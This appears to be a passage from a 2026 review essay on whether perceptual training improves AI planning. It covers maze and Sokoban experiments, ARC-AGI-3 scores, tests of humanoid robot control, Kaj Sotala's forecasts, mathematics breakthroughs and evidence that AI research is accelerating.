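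The improvement in perception was rather narrow, though. On mazes from an outside generator, drawn with the artwork used in training, the model's one-turn success rose from 10.7% to 64.0%. With new artwork, it rose only from 8.0% to 16.7%. On *VSP*'s mazes, which look different again, the model's score fell from 49.3% to 17.5%, and on a general test of questions about images it fell from 73.2% to 56.0%. The video models trained on the VBVR puzzles lost much of their skill when the kind of puzzle changed, whereas this model's skill held up better when the puzzle changed than when the drawing style did.

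This experiment also isn't perceptual learning in the strict sense, because the training gave the model the correct answer to every question. It shows that better perception can let a model use a planning ability it already had.

### Puzzles with unstated rules

Abstract visual puzzles are harder than Sokoban in one respect, because the solver has to discover the rule instead of being given it in advance. The strongest models can now solve these puzzles, which as recently as early 2026 were a standard example of what AI models could not do.

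ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what each control does and what the goal is by trying actions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists November 2026 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 also scores 98.5% and 95.8% on the two earlier ARC tests, in which a solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Smaller models still score far lower on the games, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%.

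ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* looks more closely at GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. One plan was to extend one mechanism, retract a second and shorten the first again, each to a stated length. When it could also write and run programs, it built a maze solver for one game and later added programs to handle fights and moving guards.

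So the model did at least some of its planning in symbols. This fits the earlier finding that drawing each step did not help the BAGEL model with mazes or Sokoban. But notes reveal only part of what a model does, and ARC Prize did not compare Astra with a version trained without images. The result therefore can't show what visual training contributed.

Memory made a large difference. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% with OpenAI's set-up, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns. A model that understands a game can still lose if it doesn't retain its earlier reasoning.

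GPT-6.1 Sol scores 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 35.0%, yet Gemini did better at GridProbe's Sokoban. Discovering the rules of a new game and planning carefully in a familiar one may be partly separate skills. The reversed ranking might also come from memory or other details of the set-up, which mattered a lot for Astra.

Some visual tests avoid rules and symbols. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions of 22 types about things that are easy to see and hard to describe, such as which line leads where in a tangle. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports the first results. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and no model got more than 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, where people scored 100%. OpenAI and its rivals have replaced those models several times since January 2026, so the scores are out of date. They still show that a model can be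 good at reasoning about pictures in words while its basic vision is poor.

As late as November 2026, Sule, Ince and colleagues concluded in *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* that current vision-language models still struggle with abstract visual reasoning. They based this on tests with Turkish puzzles, but trained only two fairly small models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. They also put the question, picture and answer options into a single image, so a model had to read Turkish text from the image before it could start on the puzzle. Larger models wrote worked solutions for the training, but the researchers gave them the correct answers, so that part of the study doesn't fairly test a leading model either.

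The best training mixture raised accuracy from 24.7%, about chance for four options, to 48.8%. Training on solutions worked here, although it had failed in Sokoban. One likely reason is that many of the Turkish solutions explained the rule behind the answer, while the Sokoban solutions only listed moves. Sule and colleagues also found that correct answers often came with faulty explanations, and that some training made models repeat themselves endlessly or return empty answers.

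### Controlling a humanoid robot

Language models can now also act on what they see. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well models could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

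Astra was perfect at adding a number on an abacus, playing a given melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

Most people would find the laundry easier to plan than the sum. The steps are obvious, so the difficulty is probably in gripping a soft object or placing a plate at the right angle, which is hard to specify in a few symbols, rather than in planning. LeCun's argument for learning from the physical world also looks strongest here, though the test doesn't show whether watching more video would help or a model would need practice with the objects themselves.

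All the models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. How much credit they deserve depends on whether they moved the legs themselves or directed software that could already walk. In tests earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained.

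## What was predicted about jumps in ability, and what happened

Forecasts of how models will improve at planning depend on why they fail now. If they fail because their training included too little data about the world, more video should bring steady improvement. If they already have the ability but don't use it, a small change in training could bring a large improvement with little warning.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

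Models may be limited by a lack of perceptual data, since text leaves out much of how objects move, fit together and block each other. If so, adding video to the training data should improve ability on many tasks at once, including tasks described only in words, and a text-only baseline should fall behind.

Another explanation is that models have the ability but don't use it. If so, a little well-chosen training should bring a sudden gain that transfers to other tasks, much as some four-year-olds began to match relations after a short game changed their inductive bias. Sometimes a better prompt might be enough.

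Or models may lack a mechanism, such as lasting memory or a way to check a plan against the problem. Developers could train away any particular failure, but the fix wouldn't carry over to others, and users would keep finding new failures just as basic until someone added the mechanism.

More than one of these can be true. Video might build the missing mechanism. In GridProbe's training test, the model could solve many mazes once it had learned to read the board, but it still pushed boxes into deadlocks.

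Slow improvement from any source can look like a sudden jump in scores, so a jump alone doesn't favour any of the explanations. Suppose a puzzle takes 30 moves and one wrong move ruins it. A model that gets each move right 90% of the time solves the puzzle 4% of the time. At 95% per move it solves 21%, and at 99% it solves 74%. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing what the developers changed and how far the gain spread to other tasks.

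### Sotala changes his mind

In his April 2025 post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala leaned towards the view that LLMs lack some mechanism needed for reasoning. Several of his examples did not involve spatial reasoning. When he told models to ask a user one question at a time, they asked several at once. When he planned a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude suggested that they pose as health inspectors, although their own authority would have been enough to get them in.

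Sotala compared this to an idea from the writer Thane Ruthenis, who thinks language models find the most similar problem they know and fill in the details, while people build a new model of the problem at hand. It is hard to see how training on more video would stop Claude from sending in fake health inspectors, so missing perceptual data can't be the whole explanation.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, were still fairly new. Sotala thought there was about a 70% chance that they wouldn't change the overall picture. He argued that a longer chain of thought doesn't help if it goes in the wrong direction or contains illegal steps.

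A commenter replied that the failures might be like optical illusions, which people can work around if they are careful, and that long reasoning was the one part of training likely to teach models to be that careful. Sotala then considered how a reasoning model might succeed. It could learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted something earlier. Models could often find a mistake once someone pointed it out, so a general habit of checking might catch most of them. He lowered his estimate from 70% to "something like 30% at most".

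This large change moved him towards the view that models had an ability they weren't using. The commenter also gave a date, which few people in the discussion did. The commenter expected much longer chains of thought in late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026, and the test would be whether Sotala's argument still held then.

### Should passing his examples count?

Sotala wrote in advance that if a later model passed every test in his post, this would be "zero evidence" that it could reach general intelligence, because developers could read the post and train their models on the examples. This is a sensible precaution, since a model's results on examples it was trained on are weak evidence of its general ability.

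The remaining claim, as Sotala restated it in the comments, is that developers can train models to do all these things, but the models will still show "puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks" that they haven't been trained for. It is hard to imagine a result that would refute this unless someone specifies how many failures to expect and how simple the tasks should be. Every reasoner has some puzzling deficiencies, including people. Outsiders also rarely know what a model was trained on, so a defender of the claim can attribute any success to training and any failure to the missing mechanism.

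To test the claim while still keeping the tasks secret, someone could write 100 new tasks every six months, check that schoolchildren can do them, and withhold them until the models have answered. If each fix helps only with the tasks it was made for, models should reach perfect scores on the old sets but fail about as many tasks as ever on each new one. If the number of failures on new sets falls from 40 to 20 to 5, something general has improved. Another commenter was already working on a similar test, in which models experiment on randomly generated systems whose rules can't have been in their training data.

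The same commenter warned that people often cite a failure as proof that language models have hit a limit, only for the next models to succeed within months. The psychologist Gary Marcus had made many such predictions. The commenter had collected the strongest challenges to the models' generality, and performance on them improved dramatically in four months.

Sotala replied that his claim differed from Marcus's because he expected each particular failure to disappear. He also thought the history could support the opposite lesson, because people keep announcing that the latest model can finally reason and users keep finding the same kinds of mistake. He soon found a new example when he asked Claude Opus 4 whether a coach's messages stayed within ten sentences, and it repeatedly reported messages of fewer than ten sentences as violations.

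Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. A commenter who played chess against OpenAI's models reported that o4-mini blundered into checkmate within six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the pieces. We would expect new failures like these if the models were missing some mechanism. But these are anecdotes, and people who look for failures will find some even if models are failing less often overall.

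Training experiments also suggest that what a model learns can be partly "local" and partly "general". Sotala cited a 2024 experiment in which Xie and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles. The models memorised the puzzles and had trouble with slight variations, but also got better at puzzles they hadn't trained on.

Sotala made two other claims that evidence could count against. He said he would change his mind if generalisation in larger models began to improve at its old rate again. He also expected models to keep improving at mathematics, programming and logic, where computers can generate and check endless examples, but not to produce many novel results or generalise beyond those subjects.

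### Forecasts about video

Forecasts that video would bring a jump in ability were much vaguer. Seth Herd said models needed "just more multimodal training" but gave no date, amount of training or expected score. Models later got more multimodal training and solved the puzzles, but they often did so by writing a search program, so their success is weak evidence for his claim.

Herd expected models to stay relatively bad at spatial tasks such as ARC-AGI. This prediction was clearer but too pessimistic, since the best models now do very well on all three ARC tests.

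But Herd was right to emphasise memory. Herd argued that people would be nearly useless without it, and that no breakthrough was necessary because developers were already adding it to models. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 later depended heavily on whether it could keep its earlier reasoning between turns. Memory looks like a missing mechanism that developers could supply without new perceptual data.

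Yann LeCun never expected that adding video to ordinary language models would produce a jump in ability, so the progress of 2026 could confirm his view only if the successful models plan with the kind of world model he recommends. That progress counts against a stronger claim that people sometimes attribute to him, that language models can't do difficult reasoning until they learn from the physical world.

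*Will we run out of data?* estimated that images and video would add little to the world's training data. That forecast is about quantity, and a small amount of data can matter a great deal if it teaches something that text doesn't. The controlled experiments of 2026 found gains on some spatial problems in text, but not the broad improvement we would expect if a lack of perceptual data had been holding models back, though they used models far smaller than the leading ones.

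### The jump in mathematics

The clearest jump of 2026 came in mathematics. In February, OpenAI tested a model on First Proof, a set of research problems whose authors had withheld their solutions, and judged that at least five of the model's proof attempts were probably correct. By the autumn, OpenAI's models were solving famous open problems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists a September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and an October result that sharpens estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

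Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, waves can focus very sharply only for brief periods, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a computer-checked version the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

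A result from May shows more about what sort of reasoning the models do, because the problem is easy to picture. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. Specifically, he thought it was at most n^(1 + ε), where ε shrinks to zero as n grows. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

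The model used algebraic number theory to answer a question about points on a plane. Erdős's own arrangement comes from numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at the right distance. Number theorists knew those systems well but were surprised that they had anything to do with distances on a plane. Using a structure from one field to solve a seemingly unrelated problem in another is a good example of abstract reasoning.

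These results are hard to reconcile with Sotala's expectation that models would produce few novel results. His sentence can also refer only to results outside mathematics, programming and logic, in which case he could still be right. But he had already lowered his confidence by then, and his revised forecast fits 2026 much better than his original one.

OpenAI (2026) credits the May result to a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. Its explanation doesn't mention images. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as "a straightforward query to a chatbot". OpenAI was trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems at the time. In the later *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it continues to test models on open problems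 while developing them.

Effort seems to have mattered too. According to Scientific American, the prompt behind one of OpenAI's proofs told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said most of the prompt was there to make the model "actually put in the effort needed". This suggests that the model already had the ability but wasn't using it. But using more agents also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If 64 agents worked independently and each had a 2% chance of finding a proof, at least one would find it 73% of the time. The agents communicated with one another, so this is only a rough comparison.

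A defender of the missing-mechanism explanation could argue that progress in mathematics is still a local repair, though a very large one. Computers can check proofs, so developers can reward models for correct ones, and "general-purpose" training may include a great deal of mathematics. This is a fair point, but a repair that covers fluid motion, prime numbers and the geometry of needles is hard to call local.

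The leading models train on images as well as text, so perceptual learning could account for some of their mathematical ability, but these results don't show how much. Testing this would require comparing them with a text-only model of similar size and training. The developers' published explanations point to reasoning and computing power, but a company's explanation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

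### Is progress speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of ability and checked which curve best predicted scores left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, and Epoch AI attributes this acceleration to reasoning models.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete in about half of attempts. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year. The post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

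Progress showed little sign of slowing by November 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there, and its main estimate was that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI assistance with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

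Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

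Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then assumes that the pace of finding methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

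pace ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The argument is clear, but squaring the starting figure magnifies small errors in it. Even without Cotra's other adjustments, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 becomes 1.2 to 8.4. Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain, which fits the higher figures, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

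In October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method. Sotala had refused to count later successes on his examples for the same reason.

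This result is compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments even if people still have most of the important ideas. A commenter on Sotala's post suggested that an AI might also become good at finding its own weaknesses and building training data to fix them. Each repair could still be local, but repairs might come so fast that few users would notice a failure before it disappeared.

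Forecasters disagree about how far this will go. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. In a debate Patel published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Progress in mathematics is good evidence that models can produce new ideas, but proofs are unusually easy to check. It is much less clear how quickly similar progress will reach work that computers can't check.

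### Early signs of a jump from perceptual training

To find out whether video is about to improve reasoning, a developer could give new written planning problems to a model trained with video and to its text-only baseline at regular points in their training. Video would appear to be helping if the first model's lead grew with the amount of video and remained when the text-only model got the same total training. To help identify the cause, the developer could also train one model on the captions alone and another on video with shuffled frames. If shuffled video worked just as well, the model probably wouldn't be learning from how things move.

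The earliest sign might be faster learning. Earlier training on pictures let the vision network DINOv2 learn a relational task with fewer labelled examples than an untrained network needed. Training on video might similarly help models learn planning from fewer examples. Suppose two models both score close to zero on a new kind of written puzzle, but the one trained on video needs 500 examples to learn it and the other needs 5,000. Ordinary test scores would not reveal this difference, but a little well-chosen training could soon produce a jump in only the video-trained model.

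Developers can also look for successes that are still rare. A model that goes from solving a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts to once in 100 has improved a lot, but a test with one attempt per puzzle would probably miss the improvement. After the unit-distance result, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with different amounts of computing power. The same measurement on models with and without video would show whether video reduced the computing power needed to succeed. Accuracy on single moves can also reveal early progress, since it can rise for a long time before a model completes many 30-move plans.

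All these tests need problems that the best models can't yet solve, and such problems are getting scarcer. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A nine-square sliding puzzle is no longer useful, because a model that already solves it every time can't do better with video.
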